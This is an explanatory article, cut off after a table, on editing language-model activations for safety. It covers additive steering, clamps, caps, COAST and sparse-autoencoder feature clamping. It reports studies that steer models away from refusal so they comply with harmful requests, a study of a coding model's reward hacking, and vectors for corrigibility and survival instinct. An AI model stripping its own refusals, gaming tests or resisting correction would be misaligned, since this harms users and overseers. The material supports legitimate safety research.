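# Graded and clamped interventions on the activations of deployed language models

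## How a model's activations can be changed while it runs

Activation steering changes what a language model does by editing the numbers it computes as it produces text. It leaves the model's weights and the user's prompt unchanged. Researchers have used it to make models refuse harmful requests, write less toxic text and keep to the character of a helpful assistant. Some edits add the same amount to a quantity everywhere, some overwrite it with a constant, some act only on values outside a normal range, and some reshape the whole spread of values. When a developer uses steering as a safety control, the form of the edit determines how much it disturbs ordinary text and how much of an extreme case still gets through.

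### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues edited two open models of typical depth, Qwen 3 32B (64 layers) and Llama 3.3 70B (80 layers).

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set out the arithmetic compactly. Write x for a token's vector at the start of a layer. The layer computes two contributions and adds them one after the other:

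x̃ = x + Attn(x and the vectors of all earlier tokens)

x_next = x̃ + MLP(x̃)

Attn stands for attention, the step that brings in information from earlier tokens. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, a small network that processes each token's vector separately. Each layer only adds to the vector it receives, so researchers call the running total the residual stream. A token's activation at a given layer, h, is its running total at that layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

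Because of this additive design, an edit carries into the input of every later layer, and attention spreads the change to later tokens. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice*, edited only a few tokens of the prompt and still changed the reply. But later layers can undo an edit, because each adds its own contribution and may restore what was removed. To eliminate a component, Arditi and colleagues therefore removed it twice per layer, at every layer and for every token. Lu and colleagues found that they had to edit several layers at once to see a useful effect, and settled on 8 adjacent layers in Qwen and 16 in Llama. A full description of an edit therefore includes the layers and tokens as well as the operation.

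### Directions and how to find them

A single number among the thousands in h seldom corresponds to anything a person would name. Researchers usually work on the assumption that concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, so that h moves along a line as the model represents more or less of a concept. This assumption is called the linear representation hypothesis. In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) base their case for steering on a weak version of it. They claim only that approximate linear structure is common and stable enough to work with, whether or not it holds for every concept, layer and model.

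Let v be a vector of length 1 that points along such a direction. The projection p = v·h measures how much of the direction an activation contains. Any activation then splits into two parts, p times v and a remainder at right angles to v. To change the projection from p to some new value p′ and leave the remainder alone, add the difference along v:

h′ = h + (p′ − p)v

The whole question of how to edit along a direction thus comes down to a rule for getting p′ from p.

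The simplest way to find v is to compare average activations. Arditi and colleagues ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the tokens between the instruction and the reply. They averaged each set and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The resulting vector points in the direction along which the two kinds of request differ on average, and its length is the distance between the averages. Adding the full vector to a harmless request's activations therefore moves them by that distance. The procedure gives one candidate vector for each layer and token position. The team used another 32 instructions of each kind to choose the candidate that most affected refusal while changing other behaviour least.

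A difference of averages includes everything that differs on average between the two sets, even things nobody was looking for. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, encountered this problem when they looked for a direction for reward hacking, which is scoring well on a task's tests without doing the task. They split long transcripts of a coding model, Qwen3.5-27B, into pieces of about a sentence, and a second model labelled the pieces in which the coding model hacked or declined to hack. Within each transcript, they subtracted the average activation of the remaining pieces from that of the hacking pieces, and did the same for declining. The two resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.35 (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated ones), though one would expect them to point apart. The similarity is probably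 because both kinds of sentence come at a decision point late in the model's reasoning.

Scaling both vectors to length 1 and then subtracting one from the other removed the part they shared. Even then, pushing activations away from hacking also pushed them towards finishing the task, because a model that doesn't hack usually goes on to submit its failing solution.

The choice of texts matters in other ways too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computes a separate refusal direction for each set of prompts that call for refusal, whereas Arditi and colleagues looked for a single one per model. It treats the effects of adding or removing a direction as evidence about what the direction represents, but does not conclude that the model normally uses that direction to refuse. Lu and colleagues built a direction for behavior worth keeping, so a low projection onto it is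 the warning sign. They averaged activations from a model answering as its usual self, subtracted the average over hundreds of role-played characters, and called the result the Assistant Axis.

### What an edit at run time offers

Retraining can also change a model's behaviour, and more durably, but it needs data, computing time and a new round of testing, and it can damage unrelated abilities. An edit to activations needs no update to the weights. Ostermann and colleagues stress that an operator can apply, remove or adjust the strength of an edit at once, and that removing it leaves the original model intact. A hospital and a games company could run the same model with different settings, or one operator could tighten a setting during an attack and relax it the next day. In the same survey, Ostermann and colleagues say that steering alone doesn't guarantee safety or robustness, and that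 it belongs inside a larger system of monitoring and checks.

Editing activations adds almost no computation. Bao and colleagues calculated the amount for Llama-2-7B, whose activations hold 4,096 numbers. Adding a vector at one layer increases the work per generated token by about 0.00003 percent. Setting a projection to a constant adds about 0.00013 percent, roughly four times as much, because the projection has to be computed first. The difference is too small to be a reason to prefer one kind of edit to the other. Instructions in the prompt can require far more computation. A 100-token instruction before a 20-token request accounts for about 84 percent of the work of reading the prompt, though its share falls below 1 percent when the prompt runs to 16,000 tokens.

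### The operations

Additive steering adds a fixed amount s to the old projection p, returning p + s. A fixed clamp returns a constant c, whatever p was. A cap at a threshold t returns min(p, t), which lowers values above t and leaves the rest unchanged. A floor returns max(p, t), which raises values below t and leaves the rest unchanged. Meek and colleagues define addition, cap and floor this way. A linear distributional map returns a·p + b, where a and b come from comparing the spread of wanted and unwanted text.

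Each rule can be drawn as a graph of the new projection against the old one. The slope is the factor by which the edit multiplies the difference between two tokens' projections. Additive steering has slope 1, so two tokens that were 3 apart stay 3 apart. A fixed clamp has slope 0, so it removes every difference. A cap has slope 1 up to its threshold, where it changes nothing, and slope 0 beyond it, where it acts as a clamp. The linear map has slope a. An intervention is graded when its result still varies with the original value, so addition is graded, and so is the linear map unless a is 0.

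*Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) uses the same idea to put eight earlier methods into one table. It applies the map to each number in the activation separately, while the formulas above apply it to a projection, but the arithmetic is identical. Six of the eight methods have slope 1 and differ only in how they compute the amount to add. Det-zero has slope 0 and sets a value to its average in the wanted text. AURA has a slope between 0 and 1 and shrinks a value more the better that value separates toxic from non-toxic sentences.

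They also recall the formula for carrying one bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution onto another. Suppose projections in unwanted text have mean m₁ and standard deviation σ₁, and those in wanted text have mean m₂ and standard deviation σ₂. The map that turns the first distribution into the second is

p′ = (σ₂/σ₁)(p − m₁) + m₂

If the two spreads are equal, the slope is 1 and the map only adds m₂ − m₁. Addition is therefore the right map when unwanted text differs from wanted text only in its average. Rodríguez and colleagues checked the spreads on Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, and found that they differed between toxic and non-toxic sentences. When the wanted text is more varied, the slope exceeds 1 and the map enlarges differences.

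Strength is set differently in each operation. In additive steering, the operator sets it by multiplying s, and the formula has no upper limit. Rodríguez and colleagues instead blend the old value with the new one, p′ = (1 − λ)p + λ(a·p + b), where λ runs from 0 (no edit) to 1 (the full map). Applying the same blend to a clamp at half strength gives (p + c)/2, which has a slope of one half, so a partly applied clamp is a graded intervention.

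The size of an edit and its result can depend on p in different ways. Additive steering makes the same edit at every token, so the result still varies with p. A clamp sets the value at every token to the same constant, so the edit is largest where the original value was furthest from that constant. Meek and colleagues classify steering methods by how the edit depends on the model's current state. They put additive steering at the bottom of their scale, because its edit doesn't depend on that state at all, and removing a direction one step up. Ranking the two methods by how much of the original value survives would reverse that order.

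The names of these interventions can also be misleading, so the formula is a safer guide. The "activation capping" of Lu and colleagues is a floor, because it holds the Assistant Axis projection above a minimum. They note in a footnote that swapping min for max in their formula gives an upper limit. Meek and colleagues use the same name for an actual cap. Bao and colleagues describe an operation from an earlier training method as clamping a direction to zero, but its formula is a cap at 0, since it subtracts only positive projections and leaves negative ones unchanged.

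All these rules apply to other quantities that a model computes, such as the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a trained dictionary that splits an activation into many components, only a few of which are active at a time.

### Three tokens worked through

An example with invented numbers shows how the operations differ. Along a "harmful" direction, ordinary text has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, while harmful text has mean 6 and standard deviation 2. Three tokens have values of 0, which is typical of ordinary text; 4, which is on the mild side for harmful text; and 10, which is extreme even for harmful text. With plausible settings, the additive edit subtracts 6, enough to move the harmful average to 0, the clamp sets every value to 0, and the cap is set at 2. The Gaussian map for these two distributions sends p to 0.5(p − 6).

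| Operation | New projection | Slope | Token at 0 | Token at 4 | Token at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive steering, s = −6 | p + s | 1 | −6 | −2 | 4 |
| Fixed clamp, c = 0 | c | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cap, t = 2 | min(p, t) | 1 up to t, 0 beyond | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Linear map, a = 0.5, b = −3 | a·p + b | 0.5 | −3 | −1 | 2 |

Addition works badly for both tokens. The ordinary token moves to −6, six standard deviations from the usual value for ordinary text, in a range the model's activations may seldom have reached. The extreme token drops only to 4 and still looks harmful. No other value of s helps, because an edit strong enough to bring the extreme token to 2 moves the ordinary one to −8.

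The clamp deals with the extreme token completely. It leaves the ordinary token unchanged only because that token's projection was already exactly 0. Projections vary across ordinary text, and if they follow a bell curve, the clamp moves the average ordinary token by about 0.8. This removes variation that the model may have been using.

The cap leaves the ordinary token unchanged, along with about 98 percent of ordinary text. It lowers the extreme token to 2, the edge of the normal range. But about 98 percent of harmful tokens end up at exactly 2, so the mild case and the extreme one become indistinguishable along this direction. That value is still higher than a typical ordinary token's, and whether it is low enough depends on how the model behaves, which can't be calculated from these numbers.

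The linear map distorts harmful text least. The extreme token, which was two standard deviations above the harmful average, ends up two above the ordinary average. Harmful tokens keep their order and, as a group, take on the spread of ordinary text. But the map is built for harmful text, where a projection of 0 is unusually low, so it sends the ordinary token to −3. Ordinary text as a whole ends up with a mean of −3 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which is half the displacement that addition causes but still well outside the normal range. Addition and the linear map would both work much better with a gate, a detector that switches them on only for text that needs them. The cap already has a crude gate, since it changes only projections above its limit.

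These differences may not appear in every use. Bao and colleagues compared adding a vector with clamping along it, in tests where models had to work a chosen concept into their replies, and found no essential difference. They recommend addition because it is simpler and takes less computation. However, they trained their vectors rather than computing them from averages, and introducing a concept is easier than suppressing one in text that varies as widely as the three tokens do.

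### Hard and soft interventions

Researchers in causal inference, the study of how to learn causes from data and experiments, named this distinction well before anyone edited a language model. Eberhardt and Scheines (2007), in *Interventions and Causal Inference*, separate structural or "hard" interventions from parametric or "soft" ones. A hard intervention alone determines the value of its target, so the target's usual causes no longer affect it. When a coin toss decides who gets the drug in a trial, for example, a patient's age no longer influences treatment. A soft intervention changes the target, but its usual causes still affect it. In their example, an experimenter could make a hard intervention on income by assigning people incomes at random, or a soft one by adding $10,000 a year to what each person already earns, so that education and family background still matter. They regard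 the two types as ends of a continuum.

The projection corresponds to income, and its causes are the prompt and everything the earlier layers computed. A fixed clamp is like assigning incomes, and additive steering is like handing out the $10,000. The linear map, with a slope below 1, is like a flat tax combined with a lump-sum payment or charge. A cap is like a ceiling on income, where people's circumstances affect their income as before until it reaches the ceiling and make no difference beyond that.

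Massidda, Geiger and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions*, make the relation exact by treating a hard intervention as a soft one whose new rule is a constant function, which has slope 0. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causal Abstraction* that the standard definitions do not fit neural networks perfectly. In those definitions, both kinds of intervention replace a variable's mechanism outright, which makes it hard to single out a quantity, such as a projection, that extends across many of the network's numbers and shares them with other quantities. Geiger and colleagues therefore define a broader class of operations that take the old mechanism and return a modified one. A steering edit belongs to this class because it starts from the value the model has just computed.

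Eberhardt and Scheines observe that a hard intervention's independence from other causes is both its advantage and its drawback. In an experiment, cutting a variable off from its causes removes confounding but also destroys the evidence of how those causes act. Clamping an activation for safety involves a similar tradeoff. Once a clamp is in place, no prompt can alter the projection at that layer. An attacker's prompt can't change it, but neither can a nurse's question about overdoses, even if the model would have answered better with some sign of danger present. Under additive steering, both prompts keep their full influence, so an attack that used to raise the projection by 10 still raises it by 10. A cap lets either prompt move the projection freely up to the threshold but not past it.

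## The case for adding a fixed vector

Researchers first developed additive steering to make models more capable, and later used it for safety. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) suspected that language models have abilities that prompting can't elicit. They give the example of a model that can imitate eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians. Its training text contained no prose that was both eloquent and mathematical, so the model correctly assigns such prose a low probability. There may be no prompt that produces it, even if the model has the machinery for both. Changing the activations directly might activate both abilities at once. Earlier researchers had run a separate optimisation to find each steering vector. Turner and colleagues computed theirs by subtraction, and called the method Activation Addition.

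### From word pairs to behaviours

To build a vector, researchers run the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", padded to the same number of tokens. They record the activations entering one layer, subtract the second set from the first, and multiply the difference by a coefficient. Then they add the result to the activations of the user's prompt at that layer, starting with the first token. The edit covers only as many tokens as each padded prompt contains. Adding the "Love" minus "Hate" vector made a model continue "I hate you because" with a declaration of love instead of an insult.

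The team built another vector from the word "weddings" and a blank, and tried it at each layer of GPT-2-XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. At the best layer, over 90 percent of completions mentioned weddings, compared with about 2 percent without the vector. The vector hardly changed factual recall, which the team tested on about 30,000 sentences. But steering the model towards weddings is a mild test, and they did not examine reasoning.

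The effects were smaller on a task closer to safety. With Meta's OPT model, steering lowered an automatic toxicity score from 0.134 to 0.112, while perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another model, rose from 8.9 to 13.8. With the newer Llama 3 8B, the toxicity score fell only from 0.114 to 0.108. Steering Llama 3 to continue negative film reviews positively worked better, raising the success rate from 42 to 67 percent, but perplexity more than doubled.

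A vector computed from a single pair of prompts also includes any incidental differences between them. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) instead averages over hundreds of pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same two-option question, but one ends with the answer letter that matches the behaviour and the other with the letter that opposes it. The vector is the average difference between their activations at the answer letter.

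"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" built vectors for seven behaviours: refusal, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them), hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, a preference for immediate reward, and coordination with other AI systems. In Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the corrigibility vector raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. But adding the sycophancy vector to the same model slightly lowered sycophancy, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it.

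Chen and colleagues automated the procedure in 2025 with persona vectors, which only require a description of a character trait in ordinary language. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the vector is again a difference between two average activations, and that subtracting it suppresses the trait. This could correct a personality change that fine-tuning, or further training, introduced by accident. An operator can also use the vector to monitor the trait without changing the activations. Later researchers built ten such vectors, one for each end of the five scales psychologists use to describe personality, and combined them by arithmetic.

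### What addition offers a safety team

Adding a fixed vector is appealing largely because it is simple. Panickssery and colleagues could compute a vector in under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning a model on 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. The operator then chooses a layer, a set of tokens and a strength, and doesn't have to set a threshold or rely on a detector that might miss an attack.

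An operator can also vary the vector's strength continuously, for example by raising its coefficient by a tenth, whereas a word is either in a prompt or not, as Turner and colleagues point out. A safety team could start with a small coefficient and increase it until the behaviour changes enough or the text starts to get worse.

Addition also affects text that shows no trace of the trait, whereas a cap, or a rule that only multiplies the projection, would leave it unchanged. This is useful for instilling a behaviour, such as refusal, that the model shows no sign of in a conversation, perhaps because an attacker has made the request look harmless. A floor or a clamp can do the same, but someone must first decide the right level.

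*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) argues, however, that the strength setting in Contrastive Activation Addition doesn't fully determine how the model behaves, because the starting level also matters. In a clear example, Panickssery and colleagues combined the corrigibility vector with system prompts, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model. At the same strength, the probability of the corrigible answer was 0.93 when the prompt asked for corrigibility, 0.83 with no prompt and 0.59 when the prompt asked for the opposite. The vector raised the probability by only 0.06 under the opposing prompt, compared with 0.26 without a prompt. Adding the refusal vector to a prompt that already called for refusal even lowered refusal slightly.

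### Choosing the layer, the tokens and the strength

Panickssery and colleagues added each vector at one layer at a time, with multipliers of 1 and −1, to find the layer where the answers changed most. In the 32-layer Llama 2 7B, this was layer 13 or one close to it. Earlier layers may not yet represent the behaviour itself, since activations for the two kinds of answer begin to separate by behaviour about a third of the way through the model. The effect drops steeply after about layer 17, possibly because the model has already used the information.

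Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, began with a similar scan of all layers, then tried nine strengths from −2 to 2 at each of the nine layers around the best one. He kept the layer with the largest combined effect in the two directions. The selected layers were between 11 and 16 in three 32-layer models and between 17 and 19 in the 28-layer Qwen2.5 7B, so a good layer has to be found separately for each model.

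Activation Addition adds its vector at the first few tokens of the prompt, while Contrastive Activation Addition adds one at every token after the prompt. Panickssery and colleagues acknowledge that steering at every token limits how large the vector can be before the text deteriorates, and suggest that steering at fewer, better-chosen tokens might give a better tradeoff.

**Strength.** A multiplier of 2 means little by itself, because the vectors for different behaviours have different lengths. Both studies therefore rescale them to a common length before applying the multiplier. The activations differ in length too, and generally grow exponentially from layer to layer. Suppose a steering vector has length 10. It is a fifth as long as an activation of length 50, but only a twentieth as long as one of length 200. Each layer rescales its input to a standard size before using it, so the ratio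 determines how far the model's computation shifts. Raj measures the average length of unsteered activations at the chosen layer and defines

relative strength = |multiplier| × (length of the vector) / (average length of an activation)

A relative strength of 0.2 then means the same thing at every layer and in every model. Panickssery and colleagues used one fixed multiplier when they compared layers. They note that this could have skewed their choice of layer, since different layers may need different strengths.

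### How much steering a model tolerates

Raj mainly wanted to know how strongly an operator can steer a model before it gets noticeably worse at other things. He tested the seven behaviours above on four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Steering each behaviour up and down in each model gave 56 combinations.

For each one, he fixed the layer and looked for the strength that had the largest effect on behaviour while keeping accuracy losses within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points on each of three multiple-choice benchmarks. These test academic knowledge (MMLU), science (ARC-Challenge) and common sense (HellaSwag). A strength qualified only if the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the change in accuracy stayed within the budget on all three. If no strength qualified, he left the model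 unsteered. He calls the resulting limit the behaviour-capability frontier.

He then froze every setting and tested it on new questions. To pass, a setting had to clearly affect behaviour and again stay within its budget.

| Permitted loss | Combinations with a setting to test (of 56) | Passed both new tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

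At the strictest budget, 23 of the 24 settings still changed behaviour as intended. Nearly all the failures came from lost capability or from the difficulty of ruling it out. Raj warns that the 1-point results may partly reflect that difficulty, and a rough calculation supports him. If an edit changes one answer in twenty on a 1,500-question benchmark, as often from wrong to right as the reverse, accuracy stays the same, but the confidence interval for the change extends about 1.1 points below zero, so the edit fails. The table therefore shows that an operator who needs assurance at the 1-point level will seldom get it from benchmarks of this size, not that most mild steering lowers accuracy by a point.

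The effects on behaviour were reliable but moderate. Across the 109 distinct settings, steering moved the probability of the intended answer by 0.124 on average in the new tests, almost exactly as much as in the tests used for selection. Random vectors had almost no effect, whether they matched the steering vectors in length or in how much they disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts. The effect therefore depends on the vector's direction, and disturbing the model is not enough to produce it.

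Losses were larger outside the three protected benchmarks. Raj tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on grade-school arithmetic problems from GSM8K, which the models had to solve step by step. Accuracy fell by 10 points on average. The test had only 64 problems, and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 combinations, so the average is more trustworthy than any single result. Perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6 percent on average and tended to rise more at greater relative strengths (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match in order). Small errors can build up in a long calculation because the model continues from its own steered text, whereas a multiple-choice question requires only one decision.

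Steering had different problems in free writing. An AI judge that did not know which answers came from steered models scored replies for each behaviour from 0 to 4. Sycophancy changed in the intended direction, averaging 1.35 when steered down, 2.29 unsteered and 2.77 when steered up. Steering could lower refusal but not raise it, and adding the refusal vector gave an average of 2.51, compared with 2.62 unsteered. Hallucination rose with steering in either direction. Llama 3.1 sometimes failed to stop writing, on 7 of 24 prompts when steered away from refusal and on 5 of 24 when steered towards hallucination.

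The refusal result matters most here, since making a model refuse more is the obvious safety use. A vector that reliably changes which of two answers a model picks may have no effect on the replies users see. The sample was small, with 24 prompts per behaviour, and other vectors or strengths might do better, but a safety team would still have to test their effect on open-ended replies.

### Every token moves

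The main objection to additive steering is that it applies a push at every token it covers, even where none is needed. A model halfway through a multiplication gets the same push towards refusal as one about to explain how to make a poison.

Bao and colleagues measured how much adding vectors can impair a model's other abilities. They trained vectors to make Qwen2.5-32B work a chosen concept into its replies, then gave it 100 arithmetic problems from GSM8K. The model solved 97 percent without steering, about 7 percent with vectors added to every token of the prompt and the reply, and 78 to 79 percent with vectors added to only four tokens of the prompt. Some of the loss comes from the task itself, because bringing up an unrelated subject distracts the model from the arithmetic, but a written instruction to do so still left accuracy at 93 percent. Reducing the every-token vectors to 80 or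 50 percent of their strength preserved more ability, but made the steering easier to override with prompts that told the model to avoid the concept.

These vectors were strong enough to force a topic into almost any answer. Raj also edited every token of the reply, and when he limited the strength, scores fell by about 10 points on problems of the same kind. Editing every token therefore need not ruin arithmetic, but it does a lot of damage when the steering is strong.

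Editing only the prompt is a partial remedy. It needs its own training, since Bao and colleagues found that the best directions differ and that an ordinary difference of averages can't simply be applied to the prompt. On prompts of around 1,000 tokens, the four-token edit also had a weaker effect than full-length steering in two smaller Gemma models, though not in Qwen. That would be a problem for a safety control, which needs to keep working in long conversations.

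### Steering with the least disturbance

Another response is to keep the push but limit its side effects. Because concepts overlap, moving an activation along the refusal direction also changes its projection on every direction that isn't at right angles to that one. In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) call these side effects collateral damage. Their method, COAST, is designed to give the activation the desired amount of the target direction while disturbing everything else as little as possible.

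They first scale the activation h to length 1, and restore its original length at the end, so steering never makes an activation longer or shorter. The new activation x must also have length 1, and its projection on the steering direction v must equal a chosen target, v·x = α. With thousands of dimensions, a great many activations meet both conditions. COAST selects among them by cost:

cost = average of (g·(x − h))²

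Here g stands for the activations of ordinary text, also scaled to length 1. Nguyen and colleagues used 100,000 tokens from C4, a large collection of web pages. A change is penalized heavily along directions where ordinary activations are large, and lightly along directions that ordinary text hardly uses. To compute the penalty quickly, they store the average product of every pair of coordinates of g in the second-moment matrix, Σ. The penalty is then (x − h)ᵀΣ(x − h). Ideally they would average over the model's actual concepts, but nobody has a full list of those. A sparse autoencoder could supply an approximate list, but it would have to be trained for every layer and would ignore concepts that tend to occur together.

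A three-dimensional example shows the effect of COAST's penalty on changes to the activation. Let h = (0, 0.6, 0.8), with the first coordinate as the steering direction. Raising that coordinate to the target of 0.6 while keeping the vector's length at 1 means shrinking the other two to a combined length of 0.8. Slerp, which rotates h straight towards the steering direction, shrinks them in proportion and gives (0.6, 0.48, 0.64). Suppose ordinary text uses the second coordinate heavily and the third hardly at all. COAST then keeps the second near 0.6 and mainly shrinks the third, which gives about (0.6, 0.6, 0.53). If COAST penalized changes in all directions equally, it would give the same result as Slerp.

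Nguyen and colleagues tested COAST by steering four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters away from refusal, then measuring how often the models complied with harmful requests and their accuracy on six short benchmarks. At the same rate of compliance, COAST kept up to 20 percent more accuracy than plain addition. It slowed the models by 0.9 to 4.0 percent compared with no steering. On Qwen2.5-14B, their measure of collateral damage had correlations with accuracy stronger than −0.9 on all six benchmarks. But they compared edits of many strengths, and stronger edits both raise the measure and lower accuracy, so a cruder measure of an edit's size might have predicted accuracy nearly as well.

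The comparison also puts addition at a disadvantage, because the team applied every method at two points in every layer for consistency, whereas Turner and Panickssery and their colleagues added a vector at a single layer. Most of COAST's advantage doesn't come from the second-moment matrix, since Slerp, which ignores the matrix, did almost as well. Averaged over all strengths, the compliance rates for COAST and Slerp were 54.8 and 52.7 percent on Llama 3.2 3B, 52.1 and 51.7 on Llama 3.1 8B, 19.5 and 19.3 on Gemma 2 9B, and 6.9 and 7.6 on Qwen2.5 14B. Accuracy differed by at most a third of a point. The team proved that a continuous version of their search reaches the best possible activation, but in the experiments they took a single step from the Slerp solution, which may explain part of the similarity.

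COAST and Slerp both keep the activation's length fixed and adapt the target to each token, while plain addition does neither. Nguyen and colleagues found a single target for all tokens too strict, because it would force a large rotation on tokens unrelated to the trait. They therefore set each token's new projection to α|p|, where p is its original projection and α is between −1 and 1. A token with a projection of 0 stays unchanged, and tokens with large projections move most.

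This rule resolves the objection that every token moves, but it is no longer addition. It can shrink a projection or reverse its sign but never make it larger, and it does nothing to a token in which the trait is absent. To instil refusal where the model shows no sign of it, a team would have to go back to using the same target for every token and accept the large rotations that result.

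## The case for setting a feature to a fixed value

A feature clamp is another way to add refusal to activations that show no trace of it. The operator chooses one component of the activation, ideally one a person would recognise as refusal, and sets it to the same number at every token. This is attractive because an auditor could read the edit and no prompt could change the value. How fixed the value stays depends on how a sparse autoencoder works.

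### Encoding, clamping and decoding

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has two parts, both trained on a large sample of activations from one layer. The encoder turns an activation h into a long list of feature values z, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from that list. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, gives the usual formulas:

z = ReLU(W_e h + b_e)

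ĥ = W_d z + b_d

Training sets the matrices W and the offsets b, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. Each feature has an encoder vector e, a row of W_e, which determines when the feature is active, and a decoder vector d, a column of W_d, which the feature contributes to the activation. Training favours accurate reconstruction with few active features. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 24,576 features on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, and allowed only 32 of them to be active at any token.

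The reconstruction always misses something, and the error is r = h − ĥ. To clamp a feature, the operator replaces its value f with a constant c before decoding, which changes the reconstruction by (c − f)d. Adding the error back gives

h′ = ĥ + (c − f)d + r = h + (c − f)d

Whatever the SAE failed to capture passes through unchanged, and the whole edit is a push along d.

This looks like a fixed clamp on a projection, but there is a difference. A projection is read and changed along the same vector, while a feature is read with e and changed along d. Suppose the feature is active, so that f = e·h + b. Running the encoder again on the edited activation gives

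f′ = e·(h + (c − f)d) + b = f + (c − f)(e·d)

Unless f was already c, the result is c only if e·d is exactly 1, which training does not require. Suppose e·d = 0.8 and the feature is clamped to 12 at three tokens. If its value was 2 at the first token and 7 at the second, the new readings are 10 and 11. If the feature was inactive at the third, with an encoder score of −3 before ReLU, the new reading is −3 + 0.8 × 12 = 6.6. For active tokens, the formula matches that of a partly applied clamp with strength e·d, so some of the original variation remains.

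The projection onto d isn't fixed either. If d has length 1, the projection becomes d·h + c − f, and a prompt can change d·h without changing f by the same amount. Clamping a feature therefore fixes the feature's input to the decoder but not the activations that later layers receive.

### What a named feature offers

In May 2024 Anthropic extracted millions of features from the middle layer of its model Claude 3 Sonnet. *Interpreting LLMs by Anthropic* (UCSF NeuroAI Lab, 2024) lists several, including features for San Francisco, the chemist Rosalind Franklin, lithium, immunology and function calls in computer code. Anthropic then clamped some features to unusually high or low values. The best-known result was Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration from the same month. Strongly raising the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model keep talking about the bridge.

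Anthropic describes every internal state of the model as a combination of features. If that is right, an operator can change the one feature that matters and leave the others alone, which isn't possible when steering with a difference of average activations. An auditor can also read the passages in which a feature is active and judge whether its name fits.

But those passages show when a feature is active, and its effect on the model can differ. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, added features' decoder vectors to the activations of Gemma-2-2B, generated text, and measured which features became more active in it. One feature was active on names of months, but adding its vector made the model write the digits of years. The feature turned out to be active only on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January", where a year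 often comes next.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (October 2024) tested 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet. It describes adding a constant amount of each feature, so its results are more relevant to choosing features than to clamping them. Steering strengths between −5 and 5 did little harm to accuracy on general and medical knowledge, but accuracy fell steeply outside that range. Many effects within the range were unexpected. Raising a feature for awareness of gender bias increased measured gender bias by 10 percent and age bias by 13 percent. A feature for opposition to abortion increased the selection of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent, compared with 3.9 percent for a feature about immigration.

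Some features worked as hoped. Raising a feature for multiple perspectives and balance to 5 reduced measured age bias by 17 percent and disability bias by 7 percent, without lowering accuracy on the bias test. Feature names are therefore a reasonable way to find candidates, but each candidate needs its own tests. This removes part of the advantage features have over vectors computed from examples, which also need testing.

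### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien and colleagues ran the most direct test of clamping as a safety control. They asked Phi-3 Mini for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, and it refused. They found 52 features that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They clamped each feature to 12 in turn and ran the model on 250 prompts from WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests, many of them disguised as role play or hypotheticals. Clamping feature 22373 increased refusals of unsafe prompts the most. The search needed no labelled pairs of examples, and clamping this feature increased refusals for many kinds of harm besides firebombs.

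In their main tests, O'Brien and colleagues clamped feature 22373 to 10 or 12 after the sixth layer and kept the reconstruction error. They compared this with a system prompt that told the model to avoid harmful content and to refuse users who persisted.

| Measure | No change | System prompt | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
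| Safe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Safe prompts refused (XSTest) | 21.6% | 55.2% | 36.4% | 45.6% |
| Multi-turn attacks that succeed | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

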